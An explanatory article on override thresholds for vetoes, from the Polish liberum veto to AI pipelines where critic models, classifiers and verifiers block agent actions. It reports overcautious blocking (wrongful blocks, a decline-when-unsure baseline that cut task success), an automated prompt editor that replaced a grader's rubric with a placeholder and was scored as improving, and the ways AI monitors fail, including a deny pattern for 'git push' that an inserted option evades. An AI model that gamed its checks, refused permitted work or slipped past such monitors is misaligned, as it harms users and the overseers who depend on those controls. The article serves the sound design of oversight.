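# How to overrule a reviewer who can block a decision: override thresholds and escalation rules

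## What vetoes and overrides are, and what each can get wrong

A veto is a reviewer's objection that stops a proposal unless some further step allows it to proceed. An override is a decision to let the proposal go ahead even though the reviewer still objects. Presidents and governors veto bills, committee members block drafts, and in some recent AI systems one model can stop another from acting. Any such power needs an override rule, which specifies who decides and sets an override threshold, the support or evidence that the decision requires.

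The proposer is the person or model that puts forward an action or plan. The reviewer examines the proposal and may refuse it. The overrider, who can be a panel, a superior, a tie-breaker or another model, decides whether the refusal stands. One party can hold two of these roles, but a rule that lets the proposer override refusals of its own proposals leaves the reviewer with very little power to block them.

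A reviewer with a veto can block a proposal until the reviewer withdraws the objection or an overrider sets it aside. An adviser can also object, but the proposer weighs the objection and decides what to do. In software, the difference depends on where the verdict goes. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for agents built on language models, requires every verdict to be "binding and enforced by the controller". The controller is ordinary program code that sits between the models and passes work on only when the verdict allows it. A critic whose comments are only added to the proposer's prompt is an adviser, because the proposer generates its next step either way.

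Having the authority to veto a decision doesn't make a reviewer accurate. Afoud and Wu state explicitly that a model acting as judge gets its authority from the controller, not from any presumed reliability, and in their pilot study the judge was the same model that had produced the work. A binding veto can therefore rest on poor judgment, which is why override rules exist.

### A pipeline with separate roles

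In an AI pipeline, one model can propose a plan, a reviewing model (the critic) can block it, and another component can carry it out. The idea comes partly from Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which generative models produce diverse plans, diverse critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen actions.

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of roughly this kind for customer service tasks such as retail orders and airline bookings. NOD stands for its three parts, the Navigator, Operator and Director. The Navigator keeps a structured record of what the user wants, which constraints apply and what information is still missing. The Operator talks to the user and proposes the next action. The Director, a stronger model than the other two in the main experiments, checks the proposal against that record, the conversation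 and the company's policies. It reviews only "critical actions", which are tool calls that change something outside the conversation, such as creating an order. Lookups go through without review. The Director returns one of three verdicts. PASS approves the action. REVISE blocks it and sends control back to the Navigator, which updates the record before the Operator tries again. ABORT blocks a revised action that the Director still judges unsafe. The roles are not fully separate, since the Operator both proposes and executes actions, but it cannot execute a critical action without a PASS.

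VReAct splits the reviewer into two stages. A deterministic gate, such as a test of whether an answer occurs in the retrieved text, runs first and costs nothing per use. A language model then judges only what passes the gate, and only where the question calls for it. After a fixed number of rejections, the system declines the task and reports the level at which it failed. In the pilot, the two configurations without verification answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a step cap or a token limit, while the verified configuration without a planner answered eight of ten and declined the rest. The pilot comprised 47 runs with one small model and did not separate the effect of the gates from that of changes in loop control, so it does not show that the veto caused all of the improvement.

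Both designs give the proposer another attempt. Neither gives it a way past a refusal that the reviewer maintains.

### The two errors

A wrongful pass is a harmful or bad proposal that goes ahead, and a wrongful block is a harmless or good one that a veto stops. Both reviewers and overriders make these errors. An overrider who upholds a mistaken veto leaves a wrongful block in place, and one who overturns a correct veto creates a wrongful pass. A reviewer who vetoes more readily, without becoming more skilled, will let through fewer harmful proposals but stop more harmless ones.

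Yang and colleagues report two measures that partly capture this trade-off. Critical action precision is the share of executed critical actions that were correct, so wrongful passes lower it. The success rate is the share of tasks the system completed, which both wrongful passes and wrongful blocks lower. Precision largely leaves out wrongful blocks. The experiments tested six open-weight models in a retail and an airline setting, comparing the full system with a version in which the Director could demand revision but not abort. Adding ABORT raised precision in ten of the twelve combinations of model and setting, while the success rate fell in seven and rose in five. With the small model Qwen3-8B in the retail setting, precision rose from 68.0% to 85.5% and the success rate fell from 46.5% to 42.1%. With Qwen3-32B in the airline setting, both fell.

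These are averages over three trials, and some of the differences are smaller than two points. A drop in finished tasks is only indirect evidence of wrongful blocks, since neither measure counts the correct actions that the Director stopped. Still, precision improves fairly consistently, and only some models seem to finish fewer tasks.

A more lopsided case is a baseline from the same experiments, a single model that declines to act when unsure. With GPT-OSS-20B in the retail setting, it raised precision from 83.2% to 89.0% but cut the success rate from 38.0% to 14.3%. Anyone tracking only precision would have seen an improvement. Wrongful blocks are easy to overlook because, unlike a bad action, a good action that never happened usually leaves no visible result.

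### Two extremes

The liberum veto of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth is the classic veto that nobody can override. The Sejm, the Commonwealth's parliament, worked by general consent, and from the middle of the seventeenth century a single deputy could withhold that consent. In 1652 one deputy's objection prevented the Sejm from prolonging its session, and in 1669 another objection broke up a Sejm before it had finished, according to the parliamentary library's history, *550-lecie Parlamentaryzmu Rzeczypospolitej* (Biblioteka Sejmowa, 2019). Firm opposition to one law annulled all the laws of that Sejm, because they counted as a single whole (Czapliński, 1970, *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*). The historian Zofia Zielińska notes in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* that the objector did not have to give a reason. She counts 7 broken Sejms out of 20 under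 John Casimir (1648–1668), 4 out of 6 under Michael (1669–1673) and 6 out of 12 under John III (1674–1696), or 17 out of 38 in all. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one Sejm passed any laws. The nobility reasoned that a king could win a majority by handing out offices and estates, and that a lone objector might be the one deputy he had failed to corrupt. But a veto that needs only one deputy is also easy to capture. Magnates used deputies who depended on them to break up sessions, and in the eighteenth century Russia and Prussia protected the veto to prevent reform. The constitution of 3 May 1791 replaced it with majority voting.

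At the opposite extreme, a proposal's supporters can dismiss objections to it. The same parliament had earlier come close to this. In 1590, 30 of the 136 deputies present walked out in protest, but the others carried on and nobody questioned the validity of what they passed. According to Biblioteka Sejmowa, the chamber ignored individual objections in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. The results were tolerable, since by Czapliński's count only 11 of the 69 Sejms held between 1572 and 1652 ended without laws.

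The earlier Sejm also accommodated objectors. Diaries that Czapliński studied show that the chamber struck out contested items and passed the rest, which left 140 laws standing in 1611. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?*, lists other methods: deputies postponed a dispute to the next Sejm, accepted mediation, or passed a law that bound only the districts whose representatives had agreed to it. She also rejects the view that the search for general consent by itself led to the one-man veto. The earlier Sejm therefore offers weak support for dismissible vetoes as such, because its members often had reasons to accommodate an objector they could have ignored.

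An AI proposer has such reasons only if its designers supply them. In a pipeline, a dismissible veto is typically a model that reviews its own output, or a critic whose comments return to the proposer as suggestions. Yang and colleagues tested the first kind as a self-reflection baseline. Compared with the unaided model, the success rate fell for five of the six models in the retail setting and rose for all six in the airline setting. Self-review can therefore help, but it is a weak safeguard when a reviewer matters most, because a proposer that is confidently wrong will tend to dismiss the objection.

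### Four routes to an override

Most practical rules lie between these extremes and allow a veto to be overridden under stated conditions. In a supermajority vote, the proposal goes ahead if a fixed share of the voters well above half, often two thirds, supports it. In some American states, however, a simple majority can override the governor. Cloture is a vote to end debate so that members can vote on the proposal itself, which prevents opponents from blocking it by delay. An appeal sends the disputed veto to a higher authority, which decides whether the objection was sound. A tie-breaking vote gives the proposer and the reviewer equal weight and lets a third party decide between them.

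A large vote pools many judgments, which may not be independent, while an appeal relies on one judge who may know more or have more time. Whether either provides enough evidence to justify an override depends on how often the reviewer errs and how much harm each error does.

### The running example

We can compare the routes by using the same invented numbers for each. A pipeline handles 1,000 proposals, 50 harmful and 950 harmless. The critic blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

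| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic vetoes | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Critic lets through | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The critic issues 140 vetoes, 45 of them right and 95 wrong. About two in three vetoes are therefore mistaken, even though the critic correctly classifies 90% of harmful proposals and 90% of harmless ones. This happens because harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so a tenth of the harmless group is larger than nine tenths of the harmful group.

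We assume that a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful pass does 20. A real pipeline would need its own ratio, since a deleted customer database does more harm than a clumsy email. Without a critic, 50 wrongful passes do 1,000 units of harm. With a critic whose vetoes can't be overridden, the total is 195 units, with 100 from the 5 harmful proposals the critic misses and 95 from the 95 harmless ones it blocks. If the proposer can dismiss every veto and does so, the total returns to 1,000.

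An override rule applies only to the 140 vetoed proposals, so it cannot stop the 5 harmful ones that the critic let through. Even a perfect overrider, who released all 95 harmless vetoed proposals and none of the 45 harmful ones, would reduce the cost only from 195 to 100. If the overrider also released 5 of the 45 harmful proposals, the cost would be 200, slightly worse than with a veto that nobody could override.

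## Define what counts as a valid veto

An override rule applies only to objections that can block a decision, so the rule should first define which objections qualify. Any other objection is advice, and the proposal can go ahead without an override. Narrower conditions for a veto therefore leave fewer cases for the overrider to decide.

Validity conditions also carry a risk, because disqualifying a veto has the same practical effect as overriding it. The critic in the running example issues 140 vetoes, of which 45 are correct and 95 mistaken. Suppose a new requirement that each veto include evidence disqualifies 60 of the mistaken vetoes and 2 of the correct ones. The overrider then has 78 cases to review instead of 140. If all 78 vetoes stand, total harm falls from 195 units to 175, with 140 from 7 wrongful passes and 35 from 35 wrongful blocks. Disqualifying a third correct veto would bring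 the total back to 195. Because a wrongful pass is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful block, a validity condition reduces harm only if it removes more than 20 mistaken vetoes for every correct one.

### Stated reasons and permitted grounds

At the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers develop open-source software, a change to a project's code normally needs three votes in favour (+1), and a single −1 from a qualified voter blocks it. Nobody can override that veto, which stands until the voter withdraws it. But the voter must give a technical justification, for instance that the change opens a security hole or slows the software down. A veto without one "is invalid and has no weight".

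Deputies in the Polish Sejm had an equally strong veto and did not have to give a reason. When a reviewer states a reason, the proposer knows what to change, and other people can see whether the objection concerns the code or something else, such as a quarrel with its author.

The foundation also limits which decisions a veto can stop. Nobody can veto the release of a finished package, which needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. A simple majority usually decides procedural questions. Other bodies restrict the grounds for objecting. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force limits the reasons for taking a blocking position, which it calls a DISCUSS.

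Apache voters who dislike a proposal but don't want to stop it can cast a fractional vote. A −0.9 expresses strong dislike, and a −0.5 suits someone who can find no "rational justification" for the feeling. For code changes, the foundation recommends whole numbers, since the voter either approves the change or doesn't. A critic that can return only "pass" or "block" can't express mild reservations separately, so some of its blocks may be just that. A third verdict, a comment that the proposer may ignore, would separate those reservations from real vetoes.

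A technical reason for a veto can still be a bad one. Rules ratified by one Apache project in 2020 require a −1 (a veto) to have "clearly expressed and reasonable technical grounds". The veto lapses if the proposer responds to the concern and the objector does not engage reasonably with the response (Apache Software Foundation, 2020). The objector therefore has to keep defending the veto, but somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

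Requiring reasons for a veto is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer is a language model, because a model can easily produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that graded another model's review of a contract. The reviewing model had correctly flagged a 36-month term with automatic renewal, which broke policy, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. The semicolon was a real error, so the refusal would have been valid even under a rule that limited objections to errors in the contract, and a list of permitted grounds therefore also has to exclude trivial ones.

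### Evidence that a program can check

Under a stricter condition, an objection is binding only if a program can confirm the evidence for it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested this condition on a reviewer that had more power than a veto, because it could replace the proposer's choice with its own. Ali uses "override" to mean a reviewer overruling a proposer in this way.

The proposer had to choose one of seven options. It first had to rule out any that violated a protected constraint, then pick the best of the rest. In the spatial tasks, seven simulated parties each had a preferred point in a policy space. A policy had to lie close enough to one protected party's point, and the best permitted policy had the smallest total weighted distance from all seven points. In the portfolio tasks, each option was a set of public projects that had to stay within a budget and cover enough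 of a protected group. The best permitted set had the greatest public benefit. Ali used 96 tasks of each type.

For every task, the reviewer saw three kinds of proposal in turn:

- A correct proposal was the best permitted option.
- A violating proposal broke the constraint.
- A compliant but suboptimal proposal satisfied the constraint, although a better permitted option existed.

The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two open-weight models small enough to run on one Apple computer. In each review, the model recommended an option and listed the figures showing whether the proposal and that option met the constraint.

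Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under broad authority, the recommendation became the final decision whenever the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, it became final only if the record correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommended option did not. A program checked the figures against the task data. Because the review was the same, any difference in the outcome came from the rule.

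On the spatial tasks, each model with broad authority replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse options, while the gate left all 96 intact. The table shows how switching from broad authority to the gate changed the share of cases that ended with the best option, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Compliant but suboptimal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
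| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

As Ali acknowledges, the direction of some of these results was inevitable. A gate that opens only for violations cannot spoil a correct proposal or improve a compliant one. The experiment measures the size of these two effects, and both were large on the portfolio tasks. The gate prevented 51.0 points of improvement on compliant but suboptimal proposals with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral, but almost none on violating proposals.

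Whether the gate helps overall depends on how often the proposer is already correct. If no proposals break the constraint, the gate helps on the portfolio tasks when more than 46.2% of proposals are already correct with Qwen as reviewer, or more than 68.3% with Mistral. On the spatial tasks, the thresholds are 2.3% and 6.6%, respectively. When the models generated their own spatial proposals, only 8 of Qwen's 96 and 4 of Mistral's were correct. The gate still raised the share of best outcomes by 6.3 points for Qwen. For Mistral, the share fell by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

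An earlier, easier version of the spatial test permitted only one option per task, so it is simpler to compare with the running example. Qwen reviewed 96 correct and 96 violating proposals. The gate prevented it from spoiling eight correct proposals but also stopped two good repairs. If each spoiled proposal counts as a wrongful block (1 unit of harm) and each lost repair as a wrongful pass (20 units), the gate prevented 8 units of harm and caused 40. At the same rates, in a pipeline with 950 harmless proposals and 50 harmful ones, the gate would prevent about 79 wrongful blocks and add about one wrongful pass, reducing harm by roughly 58 units overall. Testing on equal numbers of good and bad proposals can therefore make a useful validity condition look harmful.

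The original review form always asked for a recommendation, which might have encouraged needless changes even though the reviewer could recommend the option already proposed. Ali therefore added a menu with three choices (retain, replace or escalate) and ran it on 48 of the spatial tasks. With the menu, Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals and retained all 48, but it also retained all 48 suboptimal proposals and 19 of the 48 violating ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse options, three of which broke the constraint. Neither model escalated. When Ali applied the gate to Mistral's new reviews, the gate preserved all 48 correct proposals.

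A critic with only a veto could not have substituted a worse option, but it could have stopped a correct proposal or sent it back for revision. The 85 spoiled proposals therefore suggest how readily these reviewers interfere, but they do not measure the harm a veto would have done. The study is also a single-author preprint that tested two small models on synthetic tasks whose right answers a program could compute. In each run, the same model both proposed and reviewed.

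Even so, the gate is easy to adapt to vetoes based on a rule with a measurable limit. A critic that objects to a payment could be required to name the spending limit and quote the amount from the proposal, and the controller would compare the two. Objections that no program can settle, such as whether an email is tactless, could remain advice or go to a person. Ali suggests a mixed design like this but did not test it.

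### Keep a missing answer apart from a refusal

Requiring evidence gives a reviewer more ways to submit an invalid review. When Ali asked for one additional figure in each review, 38 of Mistral's 288 responses did not fit the required format. Ali's rules then left the original proposal in force, so an unreadable review had the same effect as an approval. A fail-closed system would instead treat it as a refusal.

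Treating errors as acceptable answers can be dangerous. In an early version of Wahi's system, one model rewrote the instructions of another model that graded software, and replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder, so the grader's answers contained no scores. The system silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every missing score, and those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the grader's real scores had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system promoted the broken instructions as an improvement.

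Failing closed would have prevented that, but it can also make approval impossible. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system in which models searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory, about how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked every attempt presented as complete, and all three had to approve it.

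Twelve attempts reached the three verifiers over 186 hours of running time. In 10 of them, the Claude verifier returned an API error or no output the software could read, and the system recorded this as a refusal. One refusal was enough to stop an attempt, so those 10 could not be approved, whatever the other two verifiers concluded. The runs finished normally, and the stored result looked the same as a unanimous rejection on the merits.

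The errors probably made no difference to these 12 attempts. All ten errors came from the Claude verifier, and the GPT verifier must have rejected every attempt, since only the Gemini verifier ever approved anything. But a correct proof would have failed the same way, and nothing would have alerted the operators.

The same study also gives a reason to require agreement. In three cases, Gemini approved a claimed solution that GPT rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert checked these claims, so we can only say that they were probably wrong. A majority rule would also have stopped them, because each had at most one approval. GPT actually rejected all three, so blocking them did not depend on counting Claude's errors as refusals.

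Xu and colleagues conclude that "abstention is not rejection" and propose recording the two separately. Apache already does this in votes on code, where a member who doesn't vote neither vetoes the change nor counts towards the three votes in favour that it needs. With three verifiers, a similar rule might require two approvals and no refusals. If one verifier failed to return a verdict, the proposal could still be approved. If two failed, the attempt would wait and the operator would see an error. This rule is weaker than unanimity, since the missing verifier might have been the one to object. Where a wrongful pass would be very harmful, holding the proposal and running the missing review again is safer.

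In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a separate model called a classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action, but it shows a different message from the one for an action the classifier judged unsafe. Anthropic's *Error reference* advises users to wait and retry if the classifier is overloaded, and to retry if its answer was unreadable. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user to decide when the session is interactive and aborts the run when it is not.

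Claude Code falls back on human approval after repeated blocks, but Anthropic doesn't count some of the denials issued without a verdict. Counting errors as refusals would make an unreliable reviewer look strict.

A pipeline that stores a critic's reasons should store the verdict with them, because later attempts may reuse those reasons. Xu and colleagues' system kept a library of mathematical statements for future attempts, drawn from both proofs and reviews. Of the 93 statements added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts, with no note that a reviewer had written them to refute something. One was a correction of faulty arithmetic, which a later model could retrieve as an established result. Xu and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 turned up in later searches, but they did not measure whether this led to worse proofs.

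### Refusals that no override should reach

Some vetoes should stand even when the person with override power disagrees. The case for this is strongest when one wrong approval would do extreme or irreversible harm. Suppose a correct release does 1 unit of good and leaking a company's passwords does 1,000 units of harm. One leak would then cancel the benefit of 1,000 correct releases.

Claude Code grades its refusals by whether a user's request can override them. A "soft deny" rule stops an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically requested it. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A "hard deny" rule stops an action regardless of exceptions or user requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of data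 exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A hard deny still depends on a model recognising the forbidden action, because the classifier interprets rules written in ordinary prose. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The attacks covered more than exfiltration, and Anthropic warns against treating the figure as the miss rate in ordinary use.

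Anthropic recommends deny rules for actions that must never run. The permission system compares each command with these fixed patterns before the classifier sees it. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, neither the classifier nor the user's intent can override these rules. But a pattern for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command with an option inserted after "git", and Anthropic notes that user-installed add-ons can approve some calls that match a deny rule.

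Wahi applies the same principle to a system that improves prompts automatically. One model drafts a change to a prompt, and another model, the auditor, grades it. Before the auditor sees the draft, a program counts the edits and the added examples, looks for text that would make the target model read files or run commands, and checks that the new prompt still specifies the right output format. The program rejects any draft that fails one of these checks, and the auditor cannot reverse that rejection. The auditor can still reject a draft that passes. Wahi uses this order because a drafting model can learn what wording persuades another model, but it cannot change a count of edits through wording.

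Over about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversions, but the final checks were not responsible for all of them. In six cases, the program and the auditor had both passed the change, and the system withdrew it after measured performance fell, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another was the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. The report also comes from one developer's internal systems, which outsiders cannot inspect.

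Two of the remaining rejections were probably wrongful blocks. The drafting model's instructions allowed it to add three examples per round, but the program rejected any draft with more than one. The model had followed its instructions, and the auditor could not let the drafts through. When a mechanical check is final, the proposer needs to know the exact limits it enforces, and someone other than the proposer needs the authority to correct the check for future cases. In Claude Code, for example, developers can add to their organisation's hard denies but cannot remove them.

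## Calculate how much evidence an override needs

Even a valid veto can be mistaken, so whoever can override it needs a standard for doing so. That standard depends on how likely the vetoed proposal is to be harmful, and on how much worse it is to approve a harmful proposal than to block a harmless one.

### The threshold formula

In the running example, a wrongful pass does 20 units of harm and a wrongful block does 1. Releasing a vetoed proposal therefore does less harm on average than upholding the veto when

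probability that it is harmful × 20 < probability that it is harmless × 1

Dividing both sides by the probability that the proposal is harmless gives the override rule:

odds that it is harmful × 20 < 1

For another pipeline, the 20 should be replaced with how many times worse a wrongful pass is than a wrongful block. At 20, the rule allows an override only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

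The critic vetoed 45 harmful proposals and 95 harmless ones, so the odds that a vetoed proposal is harmful are 45 to 95, or about 0.47. Multiplying these odds by 20 gives about 9.5, far above 1, so every veto should stand unless the overrider learns something new.

New evidence changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the proposal is harmless than if it is harmful. By Bayes's rule, we divide the odds of harm by this ratio. An override in the running example therefore needs a likelihood ratio above

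45 × 20 / 95 ≈ 9.5

Most of this figure comes from the veto. Before the critic's review, the odds of harm were 50 to 950, and multiplying them by 20 gives about 1.05. The critic blocks 90% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones, so a veto multiplies the odds of harm by 9. The overrider therefore needs evidence with a ratio of about 9.5, slightly stronger than the veto. A better critic, which still blocked 90% of harmful proposals but only 1% of harmless ones, would raise the required ratio to about 95.

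Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use the same quantity, the odds that a proposal is bad multiplied by the relative loss from accepting it. They prove that as this quantity rises, the best voting threshold stays the same or becomes stricter.

### From evidence to votes

Suppose a panel decides whether to override the block, and each member judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the proposal is harmful or harmless. A member votes for the override with probability 0.8 if the proposal is harmless and 0.2 if it is harmful, so a vote in favour has a likelihood ratio of 4. A vote against has a ratio of 1/4 and cancels one vote in favour.

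If the votes are independent, their ratios multiply. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for AI verifiers that must all accept an answer. Independence here means that once we know whether a proposal is harmful, knowing one reviewer's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

The panel's evidence therefore depends on the absolute margin, the number of votes for the override minus the number against. A margin of 1 gives a ratio of only 4, so the panel needs a margin of at least 2, which gives 16. A panel of four can override by 3–1 and a panel of ten by 6–4. A panel of three has to be unanimous, because a 2–1 vote has a margin of only 1.

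The table shows the average result of applying each rule to the 140 vetoes. The expected loss is 1 unit for each harmless proposal that stays blocked plus 20 units for each harmful one released.

| Votes needed to override | Harmless proposals released (of 95) | Harmful proposals released (of 45) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 2 of 3 | 85.1 | 4.7 | 103.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 48.6 | 0.4 | 53.6 |
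| 3 of 4 | 77.8 | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| 4 of 4 | 38.9 | 0.1 | 57.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 91.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

A simple majority of three does worse than having no override. It judges 89.6% of proposals correctly, more than any of its members does alone, but it releases 4.7 harmful proposals, each causing a loss of 20 units. That total of 94 units is almost as large as the loss from leaving all 95 harmless proposals blocked, and the majority still blocks some harmless proposals as well.

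Setting a stricter threshold than the formula requires also does harm. Requiring 4 of 4 votes instead of 3 of 4 prevents about one wrongful pass but blocks another 39 harmless proposals. Requiring all four votes is even worse than requiring all three votes on a three-person panel, because the fourth reviewer mostly adds another chance of a mistaken refusal.

The required margin rises slowly with the cost of a wrongful pass, since each additional net vote multiplies the evidence by 4.

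| Cost of a wrongful pass (wrongful block = 1) | Likelihood ratio needed | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 47 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 474 | 5 |

In the top row, the required ratio is below 1, so the critic's veto should not bind. Two out of three vetoes are wrong, which is too many when a wrongful pass is only twice as bad as a wrongful block. The bottom row has the same cost ratio as the password leak described earlier. Its requirement of five net votes, which seems modest for such a decision, depends heavily on the votes being independent.

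### Why the margin matters more than the proportion

Voting rules usually specify a fraction, such as two thirds. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) argues that a fraction is the wrong measure when a vote is meant to establish a fact. List compares a jury that votes 12–0 to convict with one that votes 507–493. If all the jurors are equally accurate and independent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

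The reason is that opposing votes cancel. In the larger jury, 493 votes to convict offset the 493 votes to acquit, which leaves 14 votes of net evidence. If each juror is right with probability p and the prior probability of guilt is r, a margin of m votes to convict makes the probability of guilt

r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

List derives the minimum margin from the formula, which doesn't include the size of the jury. In our terms, that margin is the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the running example, this is log 9.5 / log 4, or about 1.6, which we round up to 2. In one of List's examples, jurors are right 60% of the time, the prior probability of guilt is 0.1%, and the court wants to be 99% sure, so it needs a margin of 29. A jury of 29 has to be unanimous, but in a jury of 600, 315 votes (52.5%) are enough.

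Requiring a fixed fraction of the votes can make a larger panel perform worse. If an override needs five sixths of the votes and reviewers are right 80% of the time, a panel of six releases 66% of harmless proposals and a panel of twelve releases 56%. As the panel grows, the figure falls towards zero, because the share of votes in favour settles near 80% and the rule requires 83%. *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules* (Fey, 2001) proves that, even when voters differ in accuracy, a large group does better than a randomly chosen member if its average accuracy exceeds the required fraction, and worse if it falls short. A group whose average accuracy exceeds the fraction can still be too small to benefit. For example, 100 voters who are each right 67.3% of the time reach the correct decision only 57.5% of the time under a two-thirds rule.

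List accepts that there can be other reasons to use a fraction, such as protecting a minority or giving a decision broad support. Those reasons are good in a legislature but much weaker for a panel of models whose only job is to judge whether a proposal is harmful.

### When reviewers differ in accuracy

The margin rule gives every vote the same weight. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best rule for independent experts of unequal ability. Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that expert's accuracy. The total weight for a proposal, minus the total weight against it, must exceed a threshold set by the prior odds that the proposal is right and the harm from accepting a bad proposal or rejecting a good one.

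Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, so we can apply the theorem directly. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time contributes a factor of 9, just short of the 9.5 that an override needs. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time contributes only 1.5, but if both agree, the product is 13.5 and the override can go ahead. Without the more accurate reviewer, six reviewers with 60% accuracy would have to agree to reach the threshold, so even a unanimous panel of five could not justify an override. By one of the corollaries, the decision-maker should decide without consulting such a panel.

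When all the experts are equally accurate, the best rule is a qualified majority, which requires more votes to choose one option than the other. The required fraction depends on the size of the panel. In the running example, it is 3 of 3, 3 of 4, 6 of 10 or 51 of 100. In a companion paper, *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), the best majority also depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the body.

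*The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalised these results. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) includes a version with two separate error rates for each member. Separate rates matter because a reviewer may be good at recognising harmless proposals and poor at catching harmful ones, or the reverse. List's argument assumes equal accuracy in both cases, and he shows that without this assumption the margin alone no longer determines the strength of the evidence.

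For example, suppose lenient reviewers approve 95% of harmless proposals and 40% of harmful ones. An approval from one of them has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which means it multiplies the odds that the proposal is harmless by 2.4. A refusal divides those odds by 12, because these reviewers rarely refuse harmless proposals. If three approve and one refuses, the combined ratio is only 1.1. Now suppose cautious reviewers approve 60% of harmless proposals and 5% of harmful ones. Each approval multiplies the odds by 12, and each refusal cuts them by a little more than half. The table gives the number of approvals an override would need from a panel of ten.

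| Reviewers | Harmless proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved | Approvals needed out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 9 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 6 |
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | 4 |
| Very cautious | 40% | 2% | 3 |

With cautious reviewers, a minority of the panel should be able to override the veto. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2018), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements*, reach a similar conclusion using signal detection theory, which studies how to separate a signal from noise when misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. They show that for large groups the required share of positive votes, or quorum, should lie between the members' false-positive and true-positive rates. For the very cautious reviewers, this means a quorum between 2% and 40%. A simple majority is above that range, so a large panel that required one would block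 almost everything.

Marshall and colleagues assume that each member has already adjusted for how harmful each kind of error would be. When false positives are very harmful, members approve only if they are quite sure, so the group often needs a quorum below one half. The usual advice to require more votes when mistakes are dangerous applies to panels whose reviewers have fixed accuracy. If the potential harm has already made reviewers more cautious, a strict voting rule adjusts for it a second time.

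Designers can easily make this mistake with language models. Suppose each reviewer's prompt says that a wrongful pass is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, and this makes the reviewers very cautious. The 6-of-10 rule would then release only 17% of the harmless proposals, with an expected loss of about 79. Lowering the requirement to 3 of 10 would reduce the loss to about 17. Changing the reviewers' instructions therefore means measuring their error rates again and recalculating the threshold.

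### The cost of collecting more votes

The formula ignores the time and effort it takes to reach a decision. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of why people would agree to be governed by one voting rule instead of another. As the required majority grows, a group is less likely to impose a harmful decision on members who object, but reaching agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimises the sum of the harm from such decisions and the effort of reaching agreement. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) cite the book for the view that a supermajority is a compromise where unanimity would be ideal but would take too much effort to reach.

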